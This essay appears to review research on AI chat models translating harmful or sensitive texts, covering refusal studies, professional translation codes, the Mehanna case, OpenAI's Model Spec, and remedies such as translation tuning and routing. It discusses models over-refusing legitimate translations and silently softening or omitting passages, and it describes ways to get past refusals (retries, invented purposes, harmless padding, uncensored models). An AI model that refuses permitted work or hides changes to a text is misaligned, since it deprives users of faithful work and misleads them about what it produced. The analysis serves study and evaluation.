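Examples can convey tone better than a rule about swearing. Ge and colleagues used example translations to keep the abuse in Singlish posts when GPT-4o mini translated the posts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For these examples, they had three models translate 20 sentences, some harmful and some not. Volunteers selected the best versions over three rounds, and could write their own if all the models had failed. The models produced nine of the final 20 translations into Chinese and nine into Tamil, but only two into Malay, where the volunteers often preferred more colloquial spellings.

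For each new post, the program added the most similar of these examples to the prompt, along with an instruction not to make the text more polite. Human raters then scored 200 translations and the 20 selected examples on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language | GPT-4o mini | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The Chinese and Malay translations were nearly as good as the human-approved examples. The Tamil raters gave low scores even to the approved examples, so strict rating may explain part of the poor Tamil result.

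These results suggest that examples helped, but the raters didn't compare translations made with examples to translations made without them. Increasing the number of examples from five to 20 barely changed an automatic measure of similarity to the source text (from 69.8 to 70.1 for Chinese). That measure may not detect a softened insult, because a milder version of a sentence is still about the same thing.

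The method also needs someone who knows both languages well enough to judge an insult. A professional subtitler could prepare 20 examples and reuse them for a whole series, but the user who needed Korean for their mother couldn't have checked any of them.

### Switching to another model

In the Swiss study, switching from Llama 3.3 to Qwen3 would have avoided every refusal. Some translation-tuned models can also avoid refusals. Nishimwe and colleagues found that Tower, unlike Llama 3.1, didn't refuse to translate posts, even though it is built on the notoriously cautious Llama 2. However, it largely ignored their guidelines, so users had little control over its style.

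Forum recommendations are a poor guide to which model to choose. The users who gave up on ChatGPT and Gemini both praised Claude for translating without fuss, but in the 2024 machine translation test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model most likely to refuse because of harm or copyright. These findings can both be true because the texts, versions and settings differed. A translator would learn more by trying a few difficult pages of the book on several models.

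An unfiltered model, such as the altered Llama in the Swiss study, goes further, but it also complies with far more harmful requests that have nothing to do with translation. The extra risk is small for a historian working alone on a private computer, but a school that installed the same model for pupils to translate war poetry would also be giving them a model much more likely to help with violence.

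### The cost of getting around a refusal

Dealing with a refusal usually takes a minute or two for a single paragraph. A long text takes longer because the user has to find each gap, try again and check the result. If a 300-page court file had 20 refused passages and the retry rates above applied to each, about 13 would still be missing after a second attempt and 10 after a third. A program can repeat the requests automatically, but it may run into usage limits, as the translator of the fantasy novel did.

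A model that complies on the second attempt may still soften or leave out the passage that caused the refusal, and a relieved user may not check closely. Indirect routes, such as translating through Chinese, add another step where the wording can change. Using several models for one book can make characters speak differently from one chapter to the next.

Inventing a purpose can also affect the translation. A good translator writes differently for a stage play than for a linguistics paper, and a chat model may do the same. A user who pretends that a furious letter is material for a language class could get a stiff, literal version with notes on vocabulary. The user's real purpose, to understand how angry the writer was, would be more useful to the model, but the user doesn't feel able to state it.

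## When is it right to refuse a translation?

Refusing is right when a translation would give somebody a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Some weapon instructions meet that test, but court rulings, testimony and novels almost never do. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, that a model should stop work on any task, however innocent, when the user supplies harmful text. In their tests, translation produced harmful output for 51% of passages on average. But they count a faithful translation of a harmful passage as harmful, so the figure doesn't distinguish good translation from dangerous behaviour.

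### The case for refusing

If a would-be bomber has instructions in Russian but reads only English, a good translation may be all they still need. Translation can also bring a text to new readers. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model that translates a guide to bullying from English into French. The French version could hurt people whom the original would never have reached.

With a chat model, a program can translate a poison recipe into 40 languages in an afternoon without anyone reading it, so there is no human translator who might wonder why the client wants it.

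An exception for translation can also become a loophole. To get harmful passages for their test, Chu and colleagues used a small model with no safeguards, then gave its output to much stronger models. A propagandist could likewise have a small model write hateful text and a stronger one translate or polish it. The stronger model would never be asked to write propaganda, so training it to decline such requests might not help.

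Few people would blame a human translator who refused to work on a guide to poisoning a reservoir. Chu and colleagues want models to refuse such requests on the same ethical grounds, and they support the comparison by citing a professional code of ethics and a criminal conviction.

### What the 51% counts

The researchers had their unguarded model write 100 questions in each of ten harmful categories. They picked 50 per category by hand and had the model write five answers to each. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 of these 2,500 answers, which became the test passages. The researchers paired every passage with each of nine tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models, collecting 12,213 responses from each. The same classifier judged the responses.

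Translation, in this case into traditional Chinese, had the highest rate of flagged output, followed by summarizing at 40% and polishing the text at 32%. Writing new posts on the passage's topic had the lowest, at 7%. Across all nine tasks, the classifier flagged 4.3% of Llama 3's responses, 35.5% of GPT-5.2's and 38.9% of Gemini 3 Pro's. For translation alone, it flagged 61.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses and 95.6% of Qwen3's.

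Every passage had already triggered the classifier in English, so a faithful translation should trigger it too. A perfect translator, judged by a perfect classifier, would score 100%. A model can lower its score by refusing, by softening the passage without saying so, or by translating so badly that the threat disappears. Llama 3 looks safest by this measure, but the closely related Llama 3.1 refused nearly a fifth of ordinary paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments.

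The 51% probably also understates how often the models translated the passages. The classifier flagged about 80% of GPT-3.5's translations as harmful, but human annotators judged all of its translations of the 94 "hate" passages harmful. The two figures cover different sets of passages, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the classifier may be missing some faithful translations, perhaps because they are in Chinese.

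The results also depend heavily on the kind of harm in a passage. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of nine, that led to a flagged response.

| Type of passage | Passages | All nine models | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 93 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 220 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Intent to self-harm | 136 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
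| Instructions for self-harm | 225 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Hate | 94 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

The three types at the top are also ones people often have good reason to translate. A graphic description of an injury may be evidence. A mother may find a message in which her son tells a friend, in a language she can't read, that he means to kill himself, and he could die if the model refuses to translate it. Chu and colleagues say that over-refusal doesn't arise in their test, because their passages are too severe to belong in any explanatory or educational setting. That may be true of text that an unguarded model wrote to order, but it isn't true of everything in those categories.

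Weapon instructions are the paper's leading example, but none of the ten categories covers them. The closest category is instructions for self-harm, where Gemini produced very little that the classifier flagged, although it went ahead with most tasks involving graphic violence. A thoughtful human translator might make much the same distinction between describing harm and explaining how to cause it. Gemini gets no credit for this in Chu and colleagues' overall score.

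In one experiment, researchers told six models to check hateful passages for safety before translating them. The rate of harmful translations fell below 5% for five of the models and from 100% to 28% for the sixth, GPT-3.5. So the models can recognise hateful text when asked to look for it. But that is much easier than deciding whether somebody should be able to read the text, and the researchers didn't try the instruction on testimony or fiction.

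In the other experiment, Llama 3 translated a hateful passage 80% of the time when it was the third of five passages and the other four were harmless. This is a problem for anyone relying on the model to catch propaganda, since harmless padding is easy to add, but it could help someone translating a long novel with one ugly scene.

Chu and colleagues think missing training data is part of the cause. They read 500 samples from a large set of human ratings released by Anthropic and found no translation tasks. If the samples were random, translation probably makes up less than about 0.6% of the set (3 divided by 500, the usual rule of thumb when none are found). A model trained on such data would get almost no practice at translating ugly text faithfully or recognising the rare text it should decline.

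### What translators' codes require

The *Code of Ethics* of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) bars members from taking part in practices that might favour actions against the public interest, the law or their profession. Chu and colleagues state that IAPTI requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as material on weapon production, but the code contains no such rule. It does not mention weapons or list texts that members must decline.

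That clause rules out translating a bomb manual for a terrorist group, but not translating it for the police, which would serve the public interest. The translator has to consider what the translation is for, and a model that sees only the text often can't.

Chu and colleagues also expect a moral person to stop and report harmful material. But IAPTI's code forbids members to disclose any part of a client's material without permission, unless circumstances beyond their control make disclosure unavoidable. The code's only reporting duty concerns misconduct by colleagues. A translator who learned of a planned attack should still call the police, but the code gives little support for a general duty to report.

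Other associations put more weight on faithfulness. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020) lists conveying meaning faithfully, accurately and impartially as the first duty. The *Code of Ethics* (2020) of AUSIT, the Australian association, includes access to translation in criminal proceedings among the profession's ethical concerns. A translator who refuses every violent text leaves some defendants unable to understand the case against them.

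The codes can't settle the question, though, and scholars of translation have criticised them for years. McDonough Dolmaya (2011), in *Moral ambiguity*, studied seventeen of them and described their shortcomings. Lambert, in *How ethical are codes of ethics*, argues that they partly serve to reassure clients by presenting the translator as a neutral conduit, and that nobody should assume the codes themselves are ethical. Chu and colleagues suggest that a model could look up a professional code before it translates, but in these codes it would find instructions both to be faithful and to avoid serving harmful ends, and would still have to choose between them.

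A chat model's refusal also affects more people than a human translator's. When a model with hundreds of millions of users declines a kind of text, all of them lose the same service at once, whereas a client turned down by one translator can ask another, who may know more about the subject or simply disagree.

### The Mehanna case

Chu and colleagues cite the conviction of Tarek Mehanna, an American sentenced to 17 and a half years in prison for terrorism offences and lying to investigators. Mehanna had translated pro-al-Qaeda material from Arabic into English and posted it on a website for sympathisers. The Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda translator Tarek Mehanna’s conviction upheld on appeal* described the crime as helping al-Qaeda by translating a manual, *39 Ways to Serve and Participate in Jihad*.

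Judge Selya's appeal ruling in *United States v. Mehanna* (2013), however, describes two sets of activities behind the main charges: the translations and an earlier trip to Yemen. In 2004, a year before the translations began, Mehanna flew there with an associate to look for a terrorist training camp. They stayed a week and didn't find one. Former associates testified that the aim was to train and then fight American soldiers in Iraq.

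The jury convicted Mehanna on all seven counts without stating which activities it relied on. On appeal, the defence argued that the verdict might rest on the translations, which it considered protected speech. The appeals court ruled that the evidence about Yemen was enough by itself to support the four terrorism convictions, so it never decided whether the prosecution had proved that the translations were a crime.

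The court approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that the offence requires acting in coordination with a terrorist organisation or at its direction. Someone who promotes the organisation's goals entirely independently doesn't break the statute. So a person could commit a crime by translating *39 Ways* for al-Qaeda, while a scholar could lawfully produce an identical translation.

Legal commentators disagreed about how much the ruling settled. An article on Lawfare concluded that the case wouldn't become the important free speech precedent many had expected, and Just Security likewise reported that the court had avoided the constitutional questions. A second Lawfare article replied that the court did give some guidance on translation by approving the jury instructions. Pochon (2013) defended the conviction, arguing that the U.S. Supreme Court had already drawn the line between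 independent and coordinated advocacy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Mehanna v. United States*, 2014).

Chu and colleagues are right that Mehanna's prosecutors treated translation as part of a crime, which should worry anyone who translates for a terrorist group. But the law depended on whom the translator was working with, so the case gives little support to a rule based on the text alone. A group of scholars, publishers and translators who work on Islam and the Middle East saw a danger in the prosecution and filed a brief supporting Mehanna's appeal.

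### What a translation adds

A user who asks for a translation already has the text, so the harm that matters is whatever the translation adds. A simple comparison makes the trade-off clearer. Refusing does more good than harm if

$$p \times q \times H > (1-p) \times C$$

Here p is the chance that the user wants to do harm, and q is how much the translation raises their chance of succeeding, compared with what they could get elsewhere. H is the size of the harm, and C is how much a refusal hurts an honest user.

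Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people who want a certain weapon manual translated intends to use it, and that a good translation raises their chance of success by one in 1,000. Refusing is then justified if the harm is more than about ten million times as bad as an honest user's inconvenience. The harm from a rude letter is far below that threshold, but a weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily exceed it.

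The value of q depends on what else is available. If the manual is already online in good English, q is close to zero and a refusal protects nobody. If the source is a technical document in a language that ordinary translation software handles badly, a chat model may help a great deal, because small mistakes can ruin technical instructions.

With propaganda, the main danger is reach. One reader with a translated pamphlet is a small risk, but a thousand copies in a new language could find recruits. Yet historians, police officers and content moderators also need to read propaganda, and so do the people it attacks. A softened translation would make a dangerous movement look milder to exactly those readers. In Mehanna's case, The New York Review of Books pointed out that full English versions of *39 Ways* were easy to find online, which suggests that one more would have added little. (Some of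 those copies may have been Mehanna's own translation, in which case their number shows how far a translation can travel.)

Making a pamphlet more persuasive goes beyond translation, because the model would have to add arguments of its own. An analyst loses nothing if the model refuses that part of the request.

Translating a victim's testimony gives people almost no dangerous abilities, however terrible the testimony is to read. The main risk is to privacy, because the witness may be in danger if the wrong person learns what they said. That risk depends on who receives the translation, and a witness who described a robbery may need as much protection as one who described a rape. Refusing often does serious harm, since an asylum claim or a prosecution may depend on the account.

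Translating a novel requires even less caution. Most murder mysteries don't contain enough detail to poison anyone, because the author has no reason to give a working method. If a thriller did contain one, the model could translate the book, leave out the quantities and mark the gap. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should be similarly open about what they leave out.

### OpenAI's rule on supplied text

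In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to comply with "limited requests" to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text that the user has supplied, even if they should not normally produce such material. The rule covers dangerous information, private personal data and sensitive content such as gore. For example, if a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, the model should simply translate the question.

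When translating, the model may use only what the user has supplied. It shouldn't complete or correct dangerous instructions, or fetch forbidden text from a link. Faithfulness also serves safety here, because a faithful translation of a bomb manual keeps any error that makes the manual useless, and correcting that error would help the bomber.

OpenAI justifies the rule partly by the many legitimate uses it allows, such as content moderation. It also gives two reasons to think the added risk is small. The first is that someone who already has a text gains little from a transformed version. This works well for correcting spelling but poorly for translation, because a translation lets people understand a text they couldn't read before. The second is that many simpler tools can also translate, which is a better argument, though weaker for texts those tools translate badly.

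The wording leaves the most dangerous cases unclear. OpenAI lists steps for making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the material that the exception covers. But its principles, which rank above the detailed rules, commit it to never letting its models facilitate the creation of such weapons. A model should presumably refuse to translate a working guide to a nuclear bomb, but it has to infer this. It is also unclear whether "limited requests" means a paragraph or a chapter.

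The ban on helping with illegal acts still applies under the exception, so the model should refuse a user who says they plan to use the instructions. OpenAI handles some other misuse outside the model, for example by monitoring accounts and blocking particular requests, because the model often has too little context to judge.

Chu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 produced flagged output more often than GPT-4 Turbo (35.5% of responses against 21.7%) and concluded that newer models aren't necessarily safer. But GPT-4 Turbo came out before OpenAI first published the Model Spec, and GPT-5.2 came out after the October 2025 edition. Under this rule, GPT-5.2 was probably doing what OpenAI wanted when it translated a violent passage. The test can't show whether the increase reflects weaker safeguards or a deliberate policy.

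The rule probably survived the revision of October 29, 2026. Infobae's summary of the official list of changes mentions new guidance on using context and supporting human oversight, and an updated order of priority among instructions, but nothing about supplied text. This evidence is only indirect, but it fits thezvi's finding that the two editions are broadly similar. The new guidance on context could help a clerk whose earlier messages make the purpose of a translation obvious.

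thezvi also contrasts OpenAI's approach, which consists of rules for action, with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. A translator can look up OpenAI's rule and point out when a model breaks it. With Claude, more depends on the model's judgement in each case, which may suit an unusual text better but makes the outcome harder to predict. Google gives its cloud customers more direct control, through Gemini's adjustable filters.

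### When the victim is a child

Sexual content involving minors is the only material that OpenAI prohibits completely, and the ban covers translation, whether the text is real or fictional and whoever supplied it. There are good reasons for this. Such a text can be harmful in itself, and a translation creates a new copy for a new audience. A rule with no exceptions is also harder to talk a model out of, which matters because an abuser could easily present a story as a victim's statement.

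But courts have to describe these crimes. OpenAI allows a model to discuss the subject in educational settings, and to include references to abuse in personal accounts of harm, as long as they are "non-graphic". So a model should be able to translate a sentence in which a 15-year-old girl reports an assault. Gemini 1.5 refused to translate a sentence like that in Tekgürler's test.

A full ruling is a harder case. The charge and the sentence can depend on exactly what the defendant did, how often and with what force, so the judges may need to state these details. Under OpenAI's wording, that much detail could make the passage graphic and therefore forbidden. The rule might explain some of the refusals by OpenAI's open-weight model in the Swiss court study, although Chinese and Swiss models translated nearly all of the same passages.

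The limit on graphic detail can also lead a model to soften a translation. It can provide a translation and still avoid the detail by rendering a precise account of a rape as "inappropriate contact". The clerk would then get a complete, readable ruling about a much less serious crime. If a company decides that its model must not reproduce such details, the model should leave a marked gap so that the clerk knows to send the passage to a human translator.

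## Can developers restore faithfulness without losing safety?

Developers can probably remove most refusals from translation without making a model more willing to write harmful text itself. In tests on a small open-weight model, some further training on translation was enough. Removing refusals from the whole model is more drastic. It worked on the Swiss court's rulings but made the model far more willing to help with harm. We have much less evidence that any remedy stops a model from softening a text, partly because few researchers have measured softening.

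### Training a model to translate

*Translate, then Detect* describes research at Meta on finding toxic posts in 17 languages. Most languages have few good toxicity classifiers, so a moderator can have a chat model translate a post into English and then run an English classifier on the translation. This fails if the model refuses to translate toxic posts.

The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 8B on TowerBlocks/MT, a set of translation examples from the project behind the Tower model. They used another program to detect refusals and found that the translation-tuned model refused less often than the ordinary version in all 17 languages.

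People also checked samples of the refusals that the program had detected in the ordinary model's output, and the translation-tuned model had translated every one of those texts. The researchers conclude that this training can completely eliminate the refusals, at least in the languages they checked. But some samples may have had as few as 10 texts, and a model that still refused a quarter of such texts would translate 10 in a row about 6% of the time.

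The study didn't measure softening directly, but its main measure gives a hint. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 90% when the classifier has a translation to read. If the model refuses a tenth of the toxic posts, and the classifier rates every apology as harmless, then

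$$\text{AUC} = (1 - 0.1) \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

Removing the refusals should bring the AUC back to 0.9, unless the translations get worse. In the experiment, the AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of training text. The researchers warn that the training can make detection worse in languages with less text. In those languages, the model may have translated more posts but lost some of the abuse in them, either by softening it or by making mistakes.

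### What translation training does to safety

In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) reported what looks like a serious loss of safety. They trained three models on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task, such as French-to-English translation, then tested them with about 50 harmful prompts for each of four tasks: writing text, writing code, translating and classifying. After the translation training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98% of the harmful translation prompts, up from 29.4%.

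Jan and colleagues count each of these answers as a successful attack. But the translation prompts came mainly from collections of hateful and stereotyped statements about minorities, so the model was mostly translating bigoted sentences the user had supplied. The Meta researchers counted the same behaviour as a success, because moderators need posts translated before they can remove them.

The other tasks are a better guide to whether the model became dangerous. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama answered.

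| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | Writing text | Writing code | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 29.4% | 0% | 39.2% | 80.4% |
| Trained on translation | 98% | 0% | 25.5% | 91% |
| Trained on translation and general safety examples | 98% | 0% | 2% | 52.7% |
| Trained on translation and safety examples for all four tasks | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Translation training didn't make the model write harmful text, and it wrote harmful code less often than before. The most encouraging result for translators is in the third row, where the researchers had added 200 safety examples, all about requests to write something harmful. The model then almost stopped writing harmful code, but its translation rate stayed at 98%. Jan and colleagues treat that unchanged rate as a failure of the safety examples, but it is close to ideal for a court or a historian.

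The translation examples seem to have limited the safety examples' effect on translation. When the researchers trained Llama on summaries instead, the same 200 safety examples cut the share of harmful translation prompts it answered from 43.1% to 2%.

However, refusals of translation prompts can also drop because a model has become less cautious in general. Training on ordinary computer code also made Llama answer every harmful translation prompt, but it then answered 90.2% of the harmful coding prompts as well. Developers therefore have to test other tasks before concluding that a model has learned to treat translation differently.

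The results also varied between models. GPT-4o-mini answered 91.8% of the harmful translation prompts before any further training, so it had few refusals to remove. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 14.3% before the translation training and 8.2% after it, a drop of about three prompts.

For the last row of the table, Jan and colleagues used safety examples that also taught the model to refuse harmful translations. The response rate on harmless translation prompts fell only slightly for Llama, from 96% to 95%, and for GPT-4o-mini, from 97.6% to 96.7%. Gemini's fell from 95.2% to 82.8%, so it failed to answer about one harmless prompt in six. Jan and colleagues describe the effect on helpfulness as minimal, which is fair for Llama and GPT-4o-mini but not for Gemini. Gemini had already been answering very few of the hateful prompts, so its users lost many ordinary translations for little gain in safety.

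These are small tests, and the judge recorded only whether a model answered, not whether it translated well. Still, they suggest it would be sensible to combine general safety examples with many translations of ugly but legitimate text, and to teach the model to refuse only the rare texts that give someone a dangerous ability. The translations would have to be as rude as their sources, because a model that learns from prim ones will probably soften the texts it used to refuse.

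### Teaching refusal without the apology

Another remedy changes the examples used in safety training. Over-refusal arises partly because models link refusal to harmless wording, and the stock apology that opens most refusals may strengthen that link. *Refuse without Refusal* separated the apology from the reasons in the responses of 256 safety examples, then trained copies of small models on different versions of these examples, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

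In one example, a user asked how to blow up a balloon. The copy trained on apologies and reasons refused, saying this could cause harm, while the copy trained only on reasons gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second copy refused, saying this was illegal and dangerous.

The table shows the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered in each of four sets. Two sets contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the other two contain harmful ones. In the last row, the reasons named the act the user asked about, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior".

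| Safety responses in training | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the apology made Llama much more useful and only slightly less safe. Mistral's model improved by similar amounts, but its rate of harmful answers rose from at most 1% to between 4% and 6%. On four tests that use jailbreaks and other difficult prompts, Llama gave harmful answers about as often with reasons only (20% on average) as with both the apology and the reasons (21%).

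The apology's meaning seems to matter less than its repetition. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons, the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening may let the model choose a type of response based on a few alarming words, before it uses the rest of the question. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share only from 39% to 55%.

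The researchers didn't test translation. The benefit might be smaller there, because training a model on better-worded refusals of other requests doesn't teach it that translating a real death threat is harmless.

Dropping the apology could also make refusals harder to notice. A Korean paragraph about why threats are wrong could pass for a translation, and a program that searches for "sorry" would miss it. An app that uses this method should report a refusal separately, for example with an error message in the user's language.

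### Sending difficult passages to another system

A developer can also leave the chat model as it is and send some passages elsewhere. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, did this at the chip company NVIDIA while translating training data from English into Hindi. Llama 3.1 405B translated most of it. A safety classifier picked out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, and the researchers sent these to Google Cloud Translation because chat models often refuse such text. (They needed the unsafe examples to teach a Hindi model what to refuse.)

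The remaining refusals depend on how well the classifier predicts what the chat model will decline. If the model would refuse a share r of passages, and the classifier catches a share c of those, the share still refused is

$$r_{\text{left}} = r(1 - c)$$

Suppose a model would refuse 18 of the 300 passages in a court file, or 6%. A classifier that catches 90% of those would miss about two. The program could then check the output for refusals and send those two on as well.

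Paul and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this routing by itself. They found that conventional translation systems often damage computer code, web addresses and tables, and that translating line by line can break the connections between sentences. On ordinary text the loss of quality may be modest. When an AI judge checked translations of the 200,000 examples in the main set, it gave full marks to about 100,000 of Llama's and about 90,000 of Google's. The judge was a version of Llama, so it may have favoured Llama's style.

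The larger risk is that routing replaces refusals with softened translations. In the study of swearing in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Google Translate toned down 91% of the expressions it put into Arabic. In a novel, the routed passages would also tend to be the most violent or emotional ones, so a character's voice might change just as an argument turned into a fight. A translation-tuned model would probably handle these passages better than an older system, since it can process a whole scene at once.

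Routing also doesn't determine which texts a model should refuse. A conventional system may translate a weapon manual just as it would a ruling. That mattered little to Paul and colleagues because they were preparing training data, but a public app would need a separate check for the few texts too dangerous to translate.

### Partial answers and partial translations

OpenAI's safe-completion training scores an answer by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, which encourages a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright. In Yuan and colleagues' main example, a user asks for the electrical current, wiring and battery needed to set off a firework-like charge from 25 metres away. An older model, o3, gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user bluntly asked how to light it. GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to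 safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completion and the other using refusal training. People compared the two versions' answers to prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

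Yuan and colleagues' paper includes no translation task, so what follows is inference. The user who asked about the charge can see that the answer leaves out the numbers. But if a translation leaves something out without marking the omission, its readers will assume that the source text doesn't contain it either, and so will be misinformed about the source.

Suppose a witness says, "He held a knife to my throat and said he would kill my sister if I screamed." A model might translate this as "He threatened me." That is accurate but incomplete, and a lawyer who read only the translation would conclude that the witness hadn't mentioned a weapon. "He threatened me [details of a weapon and a threat to a relative omitted]" would still be a poor translation, but the lawyer would know to ask for the rest.

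The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec already has a similar rule for changes required by local law. When the law requires a model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what kind of information it removed and why, and identify anything it added. The rule doesn't cover cuts that a model makes under OpenAI's own safety policy, but the same notice would work well there.

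A developer could build this into the training score. Let m be 1 if the model discloses every deliberate change to the source text and 0.5 if it hides one. The reward for a response would then be

$$r = h \times s \times m$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. In the earlier invented example of an abusive letter, the toned-down translation beat the faithful one by 0.7 to 0.4. With m, the toned-down version's reward falls to 0.35. A translation with a clearly marked gap, which might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, now beats both.

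A translation that marks an omission should score highest only when the safety policy rightly forbids part of the text, which is rarely the case with an abusive letter. The models that assign the scores already receive the source text in the user's prompt, so they could compare the translation with it. However, they would have to detect softened wording reliably, which AI judges have so far done badly.

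Other researchers are trying to improve the refusals. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the response towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. An explanation would help a clerk identify which passage to send to a human translator, but it would not provide the translation.

### Measuring more than refusals

A developer who tracks only refusals could adopt one of these remedies and end up with less faithful translations. A fuller test would count refusals, disclaimers, softening, inserted comments and omissions separately. An omission here is any part of the source text that the translation leaves out without marking the gap.

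The test would use rulings, testimony, subtitles, novels and social media posts, with some harmless texts for comparison. Before running any model, bilingual experts would list the details that a translation of each text must keep, such as the knife, the throat and the sister. They could then count how many of those details each translation omits. They would also look for claims that the translation adds to the source, and rate the force of both versions to measure softening.

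A program could count the refusals, but people would have to check a sample in every language. When the Meta researchers did this, they found that all the German and Thai responses their program had marked as refusals were correctly marked, but only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were. If a program marks 10% of responses as refusals and only 40% of those are real, the true rate may be nearer 4%, plus any refusals the program missed.

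AI judges may be good enough for some of the other work. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* separated full answers from partial refusals and overcautious ones, and its verdicts agreed well with human ratings (kappa = 0.81). Developers could adapt it to find disclaimers.

Each model should translate each text several times, because refusals are partly random. Repeated runs are less informative than new texts, though. If n texts each have k runs, and a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between the texts, the test is about as informative as a single run on this many texts:

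$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The corrected estimate of ρ from the Swiss court study is about 0.6. At that value, three runs on each of 100 texts give about as much information as one run on each of 136 texts, although the same number of runs could cover 300 texts once. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on more texts. Two or three runs per text are still useful, because a single run can't distinguish a passage that the model always refuses from one that it refuses a third of the time.

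The developer would also need a separate test of harmful compliance. It should consist mostly of direct requests for harmful material, with a few supplied texts that the model should decline under the developer's policy. It should also include some dangerous instructions with a step missing, to check whether the model adds the step while translating. The developer shouldn't follow Jan and colleagues in counting a faithful translation of a hateful post as harm.

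The results might look like the table below. All the figures are invented. Each translation appears only under its most serious fault, so the first six rows add up to 100%.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Disclaimer | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Softening | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| Inserted comment | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Omission | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| No fault | 70% | 90% | 96% |
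| Harmful requests answered (separate test) | 3% | 4% | 55% |

Model A has the lowest refusal rate but the fewest faithful translations. Hidden faults (softening, inserted comments or omissions) appear in 23.5% of its translations. Model B refuses ten times as often, but only 4% of its translations contain such a fault.

Model C is the most faithful, but it answers more than half of the harmful requests. For a public app, Model B would be the better choice, with a human translator or a second model handling the 5% it refuses.
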